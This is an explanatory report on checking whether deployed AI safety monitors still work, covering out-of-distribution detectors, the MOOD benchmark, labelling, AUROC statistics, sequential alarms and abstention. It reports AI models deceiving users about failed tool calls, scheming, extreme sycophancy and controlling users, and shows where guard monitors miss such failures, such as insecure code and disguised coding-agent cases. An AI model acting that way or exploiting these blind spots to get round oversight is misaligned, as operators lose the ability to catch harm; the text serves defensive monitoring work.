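In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the case and the mean. In many dimensions, a small departure from the mean gives a large distance if the safe conversations hardly vary in that direction.

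Another detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The developer trains a language model on safe conversations and treats high perplexity in a new conversation as a sign that the conversation is unfamiliar. But averaging over a long conversation can hide a few suspicious tokens, and *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) notes that models of this general type sometimes assign high probability to data unlike anything in their training.

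*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such detectors help a guard model. Existing guard models' training data may already include most known failures, so the researchers trained their own guard models on a narrow dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that it excluded: jailbreaks, two kinds of deception about software tools, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy, and attempts to control the user. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

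They combined the scores by adding a multiple of the OOD score to the guard's score, choosing the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
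| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding OOD detectors raised average recall from 39% to 45% or 46%, but those averages include the test set of familiar harm, where recall was about 91% throughout. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%, so the monitors were worse at catching new failures than the overall averages indicate, but the detectors helped slightly more. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard from the Qwen2.5 family, combined with both detectors, also had slightly higher average recall (36.7%) than a 32-billion-parameter guard alone (36.0%).

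Almost none of the improvement came from tool deception or insecure code. The guard flagged none of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code, so an operator who relied on it would have cleared them all. A score with no information would have flagged about 20 at the same threshold, so the guard seems to have scored these conversations lower than ordinary safe chat. This doesn't prove an inversion, because the insecure code was compared with chat rather than with secure code.

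### Why unfamiliarity can survive an inversion

A guard model learns a direction from safe to unsafe, and its ranking reverses when harmful cases shift backwards along that direction, past the safe ones. The Mahalanobis detector is fitted only to safe cases, and its score rises with distance from them in any direction. A shift that reverses the guard's ranking therefore doesn't necessarily reverse the detector's.

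The two-sided alarm described earlier is a simple detector of this kind. It goes off when a bell-curve score is far from the benign mean of −1 in either direction. Harmful scores are centred 2 away from that mean both before the shift and after the quiet inversion, so in both cases the distance from the mean has an AUROC of 0.855 and the alarm catches 28% of harmful cases. The ordinary score catches 37% of familiar harm, so an operator who uses the alarm instead loses some recall there but is protected against the inversion.

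The detector can't recover information that the activations don't contain. In case (a), harmful cases have exactly the same scores as benign ones, so their distances from −1 are also the same. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector reads the guard's own activations, which worked better than those of the original language model (44.8% average recall against 39.4%). It could still miss some of the same cases as the guard, because training a guard may erase distinctions that didn't matter in its training data. When the researchers plotted the activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. The detector helped most with failures far from that line and less with sycophantic and controlling responses, which lay close to it.

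Unfamiliarity scores can themselves be inverted, like the image detectors described earlier. In case (d), the distance from −1 has an AUROC of 0.145, because the benign cases are now the unfamiliar ones.

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often harmless but unfamiliar inputs are flagged. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. If 5% of an operator's users switched to Swahili, the Mahalanobis system would flag about 6% of all safe traffic, up from 1%.

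Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define what is familiar reduced the share of the Swahili test set that the system flagged to 7.6%, while average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. But somebody first has to check that the 20 conversations are safe, and harmful Swahili conversations will also look more familiar afterwards. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show how many of them the updated system would miss. It also can't show whether the guard made no errors on safe Swahili because it understands the language or because it scores everything in Swahili as safe.

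Ganguly and colleagues report a much better result across languages. Their detector uses no harmful examples and instead compares each prompt with safe ones using three text-embedding models. Its performance varies by less than 2% across more than 14 languages, even though they describe its training data as entirely English. Embeddings that place translations close together could explain part of the difference from MOOD. However, they say their tests compare harmful prompts from each benchmark with safe prompts from their own general collection. If they did the same for the multilingual benchmark, a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would have scored extremely well. The Swahili test would have revealed this flaw, because all 500 of its conversations are safe.

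## Using labelled cases to identify the failure

Scores alone can't show whether a monitor ranks harmful cases above or below harmless ones, so someone has to label individual cases as harmful or harmless. Labelling is slow and harm is rare, so an operator needs to know which cases to label, how many are enough, and what to calculate from the labels.

### Where labels come from

The easiest labels to get come from alarms, because people review those anyway. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads agents' sessions after they end and sends the suspicious ones to people. An alarm alone is not a label. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag calls for a review and doesn't establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

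Reviewed alarms show what share of alarms is correct, but they contain none of the harm that the monitor missed. They also give a misleading AUROC. Even when the bell-curve monitor is healthy, calculating its AUROC only from cases above the alarm threshold gives 0.71 instead of 0.921, because the low-scoring benign cases are missing.

Random review of unflagged traffic fills this gap. Suppose a system receives 100,000 cases a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful, and sends a random 5% of the unflagged cases to reviewers. The reviewers will examine about 5,000 cases a day and find at most about five harmful ones. The sample represents all unflagged traffic, including attacks that nobody has thought of, but reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless cases.

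Reviewers can find harm faster if they choose cases by score, such as by taking more from the top and bottom of the scale than from the middle. This makes the sample unrepresentative, but the operator can correct for that if they record each case's chance of being chosen. The correction is harder when the selection is more elaborate. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. Cases found this way are useful as examples of failure, but the operator can't use them to estimate how common the failure is without knowing how likely the search was to select each one.

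Planted cases are harmful examples that the operator inserts into the traffic. The operator knows their labels in advance, and they test the whole system, including the software around the monitor. But they resemble attacks that somebody has already imagined. If they come from the pre-launch test set, the monitor will probably rank them as well as it did before launch, even if it ranks new attacks badly.

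Incidents supply labels for failures that nobody imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new evaluations. Labels from incidents arrive late, though, and in small numbers. OpenAI introduced its public reporting scheme in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports covering the previous six months.

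Incidents also overrepresent harm that somebody noticed. OpenAI has used reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions that a model has let them down, even when the users don't realise it. That may work well when the user is the victim, but someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon has no reason to sound disappointed. And if investigators discovered most incidents through the monitor's own alarms, its recall on those incidents will greatly overstate its recall on all harmful cases.

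These sources complement each other. OpenAI evaluates its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has red-teamers try to defeat the system.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Many systems use a language model as the reviewer, at least at first. If it misses the same harmful cases as the monitor, its labels will hide the failure. Suppose a disguise moves the scores of half of all harmful cases down to N(−3, 1), as in the quiet inversion, while the other half keep their old scores. The true AUROC is 0.5. If the reviewing model also labels the disguised cases benign but labels the rest correctly, the AUROC calculated from its labels is 0.92. Reviewing more cases with the same model won't correct this error.

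People therefore need to label some cases themselves, including a random sample of those the reviewing model considers benign. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, show how to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average of automatic labels on a large sample + average of (human label − automatic label) on a small sample

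where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. (Their method works with any bounded loss, and can give the automatic labels less weight.) Suppose a reviewing model labels 10,000 cleared cases and finds 20 harmful ones, or 0.2%. People then label another 1,000 at random. They find five harmful cases, of which the model recognised two, so the correction is 3 in 1,000 and the estimate rises to 0.5%.

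The estimate is right on average however bad the reviewing model is, but any single estimate can be badly wrong if the model's mistakes are rare. If people had labelled only 200 cases, there would have been a 55% chance that those cases included none of the model's misses, which would have made the correction zero.

Benign cases wrongly labelled harmful are a more common problem. If one case in a hundred is harmful and a reviewer wrongly calls 1% of benign cases harmful, about half the harmful labels are wrong. The bell-curve monitor's AUROC would then appear to be 0.71, because the mislabelled cases have ordinary benign scores. If one case in a thousand is harmful, there are ten wrong harmful labels for each right one, and the AUROC would appear to be 0.54. To correct this, a second reviewer only needs to check the cases that the first one called harmful.

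### How many cases are enough

Take each harmful case and find the share of benign cases that score below it. The AUROC is the average of these shares. If the scores are uninformative, a harmful case is equally likely to fall anywhere among the benign ones, so each share behaves like a random number between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√12 = 0.289. For *m* harmful and *n* benign cases, the exact standard error under chance ranking is

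SE = √[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)]

which is close to 0.289/√*m* when benign cases are plentiful. The number of harmful cases therefore determines the precision. The table assumes 1,000 benign cases, and the last two columns show how many cases people would have to review at random, on average, to find that many harmful ones.

| Harmful cases | SE under chance | Range of 95% of chance results | Reviews if 1 in 100 is harmful | Reviews if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
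|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.25–0.75 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.37–0.63 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.42–0.58 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.44–0.56 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Five harmful cases are enough to expose a severe inversion. With five, an observed AUROC of 0.2 is 2.3 standard errors below 0.5, and a monitor that ranked cases at random would have about a 1 in 120 chance of scoring that low. But the number of harmful cases that reviewers find also depends on chance. If one case in a thousand is harmful, reviewing 5,000 cases gives only a 56% chance of finding at least five harmful ones, and a 95% chance requires about 9,200 reviews.

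A modest loss of information is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the AUROC has fallen from 0.92 to 0.85, the operator needs about 35 harmful cases, even if they know the launch figure exactly. If one case in a thousand is harmful, they would have to review about 35,000 randomly chosen cases to find that many.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. Five prompts from one attacker's script may carry little more information than one.

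Reviewing by score band can save a lot of work if the operator suspects a quiet inversion. Under such an inversion, when one case in a thousand is harmful, the lowest-scoring 5% of traffic contains 64% of the harmful cases, and the highest-scoring 5% contains about one in 7,500 of them. The next table shows what reviewers should expect if they examine 400 cases from the lowest-scoring 5%.

| State of the monitor | Share of all harmful cases in the bottom 5% | Harmful cases expected in 400 reviews |
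|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Uninformative | 5% | 0.4 |
| Quiet inversion | 64% | 5 |

Reviewers therefore find as many harmful cases in 400 reviews as they would in 5,000 random ones. Finding even one is strong evidence that the monitor no longer ranks cases as it did at launch, but it doesn't prove that the monitor is inverted. Reviewers would also find five harmful cases in 400 if the monitor were uninformative and harm had become thirteen times as common. To tell these possibilities apart, they need to sample the rest of the scale too.

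### The diagnosis, step by step

Suppose the bell-curve monitor handles 200,000 cases in a month, from chat, coding agents and uploaded documents. The operator has a random sample of 2,000 labelled, and 22 are harmful. Before calculating an AUROC, the operator should check that every score is real.

Twenty of the cases have a score of exactly 0. According to the logs, the monitor timed out on all of them and the software filled in the number. Two are harmful and 18 benign, so scores are missing for 9% of harmful cases and 0.9% of benign ones. Two cases are too few to prove that harmful requests cause time-outs, but the operator should investigate the possibility. The operator sets the 20 cases aside and reports them separately. Among the remaining cases, the benign scores in each group still follow N(−1, 1), as they did at launch.

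| Source | Benign cases | Scores of the harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,390 | −0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.5 |
| Coding agents | 380 | −4.4, −3.8, −3.3, −3.0, −2.7, −2.2, −1.6 |
| Documents | 190 | −2.4, −1.4, −0.1 |

Next comes the AUROC with an interval. Over all 20 harmful cases, the average share of benign cases scoring lower is 0.55. The formula for chance ranking would be the wrong one for the interval, because it assumes that the scores are uninformative. The operator should use the actual spread of the 20 shares, which has a standard deviation of 0.435. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 0.097, and allowing for the small sample gives a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.76. (Resampling the cases many times, as Luo and colleagues do for their intervals, is an alternative.)

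That looks like an uninformative monitor, except that the harmful cases' scores are suspiciously spread out. Fourteen of the 20 harmful cases score in the top or bottom tenth of the benign range, where we would expect only four if the monitor were uninformative.

The third calculation is the recalibration slope. Software normally fits the regression, but a shortcut works when harm is rare and the benign scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Since this monitor's log-odds are 2*s*, the slope is half the distance from the benign mean to the harmful mean. The benign mean is −1 and the harmful mean is −0.745, so *b* = (−0.745 + 1)/2 = 0.13, with an interval of −0.36 to 0.61. This also suggests that the monitor is uninformative.

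The operator then compares the realised false-positive rate with the intended 1%. The threshold flagged 21 of the 1,960 benign cases, or 1.1%, and the interval of 0.7% to 1.6% includes the intended rate. An operator who checked only this figure would not notice that the threshold caught just three of the 20 harmful cases, or that the system cleared 11 of them without review. At launch it would have cleared about three.

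Repeating the calculations for each source explains the contradiction.

| Source | AUROC (95% interval) | Slope *b* (95% interval) | False positives | Harmful cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.76) | 0.13 (−0.36 to 0.61) | 21 of 1,960 | 11 of 20 |
| Chat | 0.94 (0.87 to 1) | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) | 15 of 1,390 | 1 of 10 |
| Coding agents | 0.07 (0 to 0.16) | −1.0 (−1.4 to −0.6) | 4 of 380 | 7 of 7 |
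| Documents | 0.41 (0 to 1) | −0.15 (−1.6 to 1.3) | 2 of 190 | 3 of 3 |

The monitor works as well as ever on chat, where its intercept is −4.9, the value expected of a healthy monitor when 10 cases in 1,400 are harmful. On coding agents, it has inverted. Chance can't explain this, even though splitting data into enough groups will eventually produce a strange one. If the scores were uninformative, seven harmful cases would rank this low only about once in a million samples.

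Three harmful documents are not enough to conclude anything. Luo and colleagues faced the same problem when they split their successful jailbreaks into five families. Three of the families had only two successes each, so they didn't estimate an AUROC for each family. Instead, they reported that successful attacks had the lower average score in all five, which is weaker but still useful evidence.

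### Correcting an unequal sample

To find out more about documents, the operator orders a fresh review of a sample of the 20,000 that the monitor scored that month. Reviewers label 250 of the 1,000 documents with the lowest scores, in case the monitor has inverted there too, and 500 of the other 19,000. Each reviewed document therefore stands for 4 documents if it came from the lowest-scoring 1,000, and for 38 if it came from the rest.

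The reviewers find three harmful documents in the bottom band and four in the rest. The operator knows the scores of all 20,000 documents, nearly all of which are benign, so they can work out where each harmful one ranks without further labels. The three in the bottom band score higher than 1%, 3% and 4% of all documents, and the other four score higher than 22%, 45%, 70% and 93%.

The plain average is 0.34, which would suggest a mild inversion. But the reviewers searched the bottom band about ten times as thoroughly as the rest, so they found too many harmful documents there. The corrected estimate gives each share its proper weight:

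[4 × (0.01 + 0.03 + 0.04) + 38 × (0.22 + 0.45 + 0.70 + 0.93)] / (3 × 4 + 4 × 38) = 87.7/164 = 0.53

The same weights belong in the regression for *a* and *b*, and in the false-positive rate whenever reviewers have sampled alarms more heavily than other cases.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Four of the seven harmful documents carry 93% of the weight, so the sample gives only about as much precision as 4.6 equally weighted cases. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

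The operator can now drop two explanations. A healthy monitor would put practically no harmful documents in the bottom band, and the reviewers found three. A quiet inversion like the one on coding agents would put nearly two-thirds of the harmful documents there, but the corrected estimate is 12 of 164, or 7%. The monitor could still be uninformative on documents, somewhat degraded, or mildly inverted. To have an 80% chance of telling an AUROC of 0.35 from one of 0.5, the operator would need about 29 harmful documents. Finding that many would take some 3,500 random reviews at the estimated rate of harmful documents.

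It helps to set a minimum number of cases before seeing the results. Gao required 40 cases containing an unsafe attempt for the test on hijacked agents but obtained 38. Gao therefore judged the evidence insufficient, even though the probe had missed all 38.

### Checking again as labels arrive

In practice, labels arrive a few at a time, and an operator will want to check for failure after each batch. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the operator tests each week's labels separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if the monitor is unchanged. Testing all the labels accumulated so far makes this chance rise more slowly, because successive tests share labels, but it still reaches 19% after ten equally spaced checks and 32% after fifty.

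In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested an ordinary confidence bound on simulated yes-or-no outcomes. Its error rate was the intended 10% when they checked once, but soon exceeded that when they checked repeatedly. They could fix this by dividing the permitted error among the checks, with the *i*th check's share proportional to 1/*i*². If the total is 5%, the first check gets 3% and the tenth only 0.03%, so later checks need very strong evidence.

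Their own method uses a bound that remains valid however often the operator looks. The operator first chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. From labelled data collected before launch, they calculate an upper bound *U* on the average loss. As new labels arrive, they update a lower bound *L*ₜ on the average loss since launch, and raise an alarm when

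*L*ₜ > *U* + ε

where ε is the increase they are willing to tolerate. If *U* is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, and *L*ₜ is *ever* wrong with probability at most 2.5%, then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Unlike a KS test, this method does not raise an alarm for harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits they had blurred, moved or covered with a zigzag. They tested for an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Of these changes, only moving the digits consistently set off the alarm, although it is probably the least disruptive to a person.

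The operator of a safety monitor should track a more specific loss than the overall error rate. When one case in a hundred is harmful, the quiet inversion raises the share of wrong decisions at the bell-curve monitor's alarm threshold only from 1.6% to 2.0%. If the operator tracks harmful cases alone and counts a loss of 1 whenever the system clears one without review, the average loss rises from 16% to 99.9%.

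An operator can build such a bound by imagining a gambler who bets against the monitor. If the monitor cleared 16 of 100 harmful test cases at launch, the upper bound on its clearance rate is about 25%, and an operator who tolerates another 5 percentage points sets the limit at 30%. The gambler starts with 1 unit. Each time reviewers confirm a harmful case, the gambler's money is multiplied by 2.12 if the monitor had cleared it and by 0.52 if it had not. These bets are fair at a clearance rate of 30%, since 0.3 × 2.12 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 1. If the true rate is 30% or lower, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

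Five cleared cases in a row bring the gambler's money to 42.8 and raise the alarm. If the system clears only four of the first five, raising the alarm takes six cleared cases out of seven. The operator can check after every case without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

Tracking several groups separately increases the chance of a false alarm, so the operator must divide the 2.5% allowance among them. With three groups, the gambler's target rises from 40 units to 120. The monitor cleared all seven harmful cases from coding agents, which would have taken the gambler to 192 units, above that target.

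But a long healthy record can delay the alarm. Suppose reviewers have already confirmed 50 harmful cases, and the system cleared eight of them, as expected. The gambler has lost almost everything and would now need 34 cleared cases in a row to reach 40 units. Podkopaev and Ramdas's more flexible bounds don't use a fixed bet, but they also track the average since launch, and good early results lower that average.

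The solution they describe is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because the operator can no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% and can control only the average time until one occurs. For false alarms to be at least 1,000 confirmed harmful cases apart on average, each test needs an error probability of 1 in 1,000. The gambler must then reach 1,000 units, which takes ten cleared cases in a row. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method, with a shorter expected delay when the shift does more harm. If one case in a thousand is harmful, though, finding ten harmful cases still takes about 10,000 random reviews.

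## Letting the monitor abstain

Confirming that a monitor has failed can take thousands of reviews, and the monitor keeps giving verdicts in the meantime. An operator can limit the damage by letting the monitor abstain. The system then acts on a verdict only if the monitor's confidence exceeds a set threshold, and sends every other case to a person or a stronger model. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. The two-threshold probe on Gemini, for example, abstains on prompts that score between its thresholds.

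Letting a monitor abstain helps if its high-confidence verdicts are right more often than its low-confidence ones. This is normally true of a healthy monitor, but an inverted monitor is wrong most often when its confidence is highest.

### Error against acceptance

The acceptance rate is the share of cases on which the monitor gives a verdict. Raising the threshold for giving a verdict lowers the acceptance rate and usually also lowers the error rate among the accepted cases. Plotting this error rate against the acceptance rate shows how many verdicts an operator would have to give up to reach a given accuracy.

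Suppose the bell-curve monitor calls a case harmful if it scores above 0 and benign if it scores below 0, but abstains between −1 and 1. With harmful and benign cases equally common, the results are:

| Situation | Accuracy without abstention | Acceptance rate | Accuracy among accepted cases | Harmful cases called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 84% | 52% | 96% | 2% |
| (a) Uninformative | 50% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
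| (b) Miscalibrated | 74% | 58% | 86% | 0.1% |
| (c) Quiet inversion | 42% | 75% | 33% | 98% |
| (d) Noisy inversion | 16% | 52% | 4% | 50% |

The failures differ in how abstention changes the monitor's accuracy. Abstention makes the healthy and miscalibrated monitors more accurate, leaves the uninformative one's accuracy unchanged, and makes both inverted ones less accurate. With stricter thresholds of −2 and 2, accuracy is 99% for the healthy monitor, 50% for the uninformative one and 1% for the noisy inverted one.

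Drawing the curve requires labels. The acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell the five situations apart, because it is 52% in three of them. It even rises in the quiet inversion, because the harmful cases' scores have moved away from the uncertain middle. The labelled sample in the previous section contained seven harmful cases from coding agents, all with scores below −1, so the monitor would have called them all benign without abstaining on any.

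The curve can also mislead when harm is rare. If one case in a hundred is harmful, abstaining between −1 and 1 raises overall accuracy from 84% to 96% for the healthy monitor, from 83% to 95% for the uninformative one and from 83% to 94% for the quietly inverted one. The results are similar because nearly all the accepted cases are benign, and all three monitors handle those well. To tell the monitors apart, an operator can weight the labelled cases so that the two classes count equally, or look at the most confident verdicts. Among cases that score below −3 or above 3, accuracy is 99.9% for the healthy monitor and 82% for the quietly inverted one.

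### Choosing the bar

The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates it as abstaining when the expected loss from the best verdict exceeds the loss from abstaining. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *c*, a monitor should abstain when the probability of harm lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the monitor gives a verdict only when that probability is below 20% or above 80%. The bell-curve monitor's scores of −1 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 12% and 88%, so abstaining between them is the right policy if the loss from a review is 12% of the loss from a mistake.

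For a safety monitor, missing harm is usually far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a review, the system should clear a case only when its probability of harm is below 1%. When one case in a hundred is harmful, a score of 0 from the bell-curve monitor corresponds to a 1% probability of harm, and 0 is the clearing threshold used since the first section.

Franc and colleagues prove that an operator who can't quantify how bad mistakes are can use the same strategy as one who can. Such an operator can set a maximum error rate and accept as many cases as possible, or set a minimum acceptance rate and minimize the error. Either way, the best strategy is to rank cases by expected loss and accept those below some cutoff.

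Later researchers trained the part that decides when to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces this work from a 2017 method that uses a neural network's highest class probability as its confidence to SelectiveNet, a 2019 system that learns to classify and abstain together. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues write in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that joint training helps because the classifier needn't learn from examples it will reject anyway. But joint training requires a purpose-built algorithm, whereas an operator can add a separate rejector to a monitor already running.

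Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In case (b), where every score has risen by 1, a case that scores 1 has a 50% chance of being harmful, but the system estimates 88% and does not abstain. It also abstains on cases that score −0.9, though only 2% of them are harmful. Moving the abstention band up to between 0 and 2 restores the original 96% accuracy and 52% acceptance rate.

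### When abstention hurts a group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out when abstention raises accuracy and when it lowers it. They define a case's margin as the classifier's confidence if the verdict is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins, the accuracy among cases with confidence of at least τ is

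A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)].

They prove a result for margin distributions that are symmetric and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of F is concave everywhere below the mean. Raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases still answered if accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and never improves it otherwise.

Bell curves and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves meet this condition, so it covers all five rows of the table above. The healthy monitor's margins follow N(+1, 1), and its verdicts are right 88% of the time at a confidence of 1 and 98% of the time at a confidence of 2. In the noisy inversion, the margins follow N(−1, 1), and verdicts at the same confidence levels are right 12% and 2% of the time.

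Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets in which a classifier can learn a shortcut. They defined groups in each dataset by combining the label with the shortcut, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity photographs where most blond people are women. As the classifier abstained more often, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but on the celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group started below 50% and fell further.

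Results for the worst group were mixed on three datasets, including one of online comments, where toxic comments that mention Christianity tend to be the hardest to detect. On the fifth dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for the worst group rose only from 65% to 75% when the classifier accepted half of all cases, while accuracy for the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The patterns were similar when confidence was instead measured by running the network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random.

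On two of the datasets with mixed results, the worst group's accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though it had started above 50%. The group's margins were skewed towards confident mistakes, so the theorem's symmetry condition did not hold.

These results don't show that the rankings were inverted, because each group contains only one label and its accuracy depends on where its scores lie relative to the cut. Suppose all the bell-curve monitor's scores fall by 1.5, which leaves the AUROC at 0.921. Abstention then lowers accuracy on harmful cases from 31% to 18%, but raises overall accuracy from 65% to 76% if harmful and benign cases count equally. To diagnose inversion, an operator therefore needs both classes in the curve.

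Jones and colleagues also trained classifiers to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. Accuracy without abstention became more similar across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy on the worst group in every dataset. The method requires group labels during training, so it can't protect a group that nobody has identified, such as users of a new attack.

### Low confidence and unfamiliarity

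A monitor can abstain because a case is ambiguous or because it is unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Most classifiers support only ambiguity rejection, because they learn how labels depend on inputs, not which inputs are common. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) notes that such classifiers can be highly confident even on arbitrary inputs.

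In the quiet inversion, abstaining on scores between −1 and 1 sends 48% of benign cases to reviewers but only 2% of harmful ones. Abstaining instead on scores below −3, which are rare in the monitor's training data, sends 2% of benign cases and 50% of harmful ones. But this second policy does nothing about the healthy monitor's ordinary mistakes, which lie near the cut, and it helps little with the noisy inversion, where the two classes have swapped positions within the range of scores common in training.

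Feng and colleagues give an example of the confident mistakes that novelty rejection is meant to catch. In their guard model's training data, every call to a software tool succeeds and has the label "safe". When a call fails in the test data and the assistant claims that it succeeded, the guard classifies the conversation as safe. An OOD detector flags the same conversation, because the failed call makes it unlike the training data. But in the Gemma 2 results given earlier, recall on this kind of deception stayed below 3% even with the detectors.

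Unfamiliar cases are also often easy. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used each input's distance from a language model's familiar inputs to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. The AUROC was 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another. Distance helped predict errors on some tasks with many possible answers. It failed on an easy task with unfamiliar requests, and on knowledge questions that looked familiar but that the model got wrong with high confidence.

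Combining confidence with unfamiliarity may work better than relying on unfamiliarity alone. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) points out that rejecting a familiar case is no loss if the classifier would have got it wrong. Its method adds unfamiliarity to the usual confidence score. On image data, it matched or beat confidence alone, while existing OOD detectors did not do so consistently.

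### Abstention on new data

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested abstention on three open guard models. They trained separate models on twelve safety datasets at a time to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct, then tested them on a thirteenth. Without abstention, the guards averaged 58–69% accuracy across the datasets. The best predictors could keep 24–36% of verdicts, depending on the guard, with no more than 10% of the kept verdicts wrong. When the limit was 15%, they could keep 38–52%.

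The predictors still ranked verdicts usefully on new datasets, with AUROCs of up to 0.78, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Even the best predictor's probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so an operator couldn't rely on them to find the 10% point. Faulkner and colleagues found it using the test datasets' labels, which an operator wouldn't have. They also pooled all thirteen datasets when drawing the curves, so the predictors' apparent skill may come partly from recognising which datasets are easy.

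Saeed and colleagues built SHIFT-JEV for language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story or the purpose of a customer's message. It sets the abstention threshold from labelled data and certifies the result. A small regression model uses the options' probabilities and a few other signals to estimate the risk that each answer is wrong. The system then tests possible thresholds on separate labelled cases, from strictest to most permissive.

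For each bar, the system calculates a 90% confidence upper limit on the true error rate among accepted cases. If the target is 10%, a bar that accepts 100 labelled cases passes with five errors and fails with six. The system stops at the first failure and uses the last bar that passed. If none passes, it abstains on every case.

The certificate is valid if the labelled cases and the new ones are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same distribution. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the error exceeded the target. They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine shifted test sets. Three training runs gave 27 tests for each model. The table lists the smaller model's result first.

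| Abstention rule, 10% error target | Acceptance rate | Error among accepted cases | Tests above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified | 43%, 56% | 16.0%, 7.7% | 15, 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified | 38%, 56% | 6.4%, 4.8% | 5, 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33%, 60% | 5.2%, 6.2% | 4, 6 |
| Conformal sets with one option | 54%, 74% | 24.5%, 12.1% | 14, 9 |

(The last rule doesn't aim to control the error among accepted cases, so its failures are unsurprising.)

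The learned score kept the error below the target much more often than the highest probability did, especially for the smaller model, even though the two scores ranked mistakes almost equally well. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability doesn't work across tasks with different numbers of options. A safety monitor that only decides between harmful and benign doesn't have that problem, so it may gain less from a learned score.

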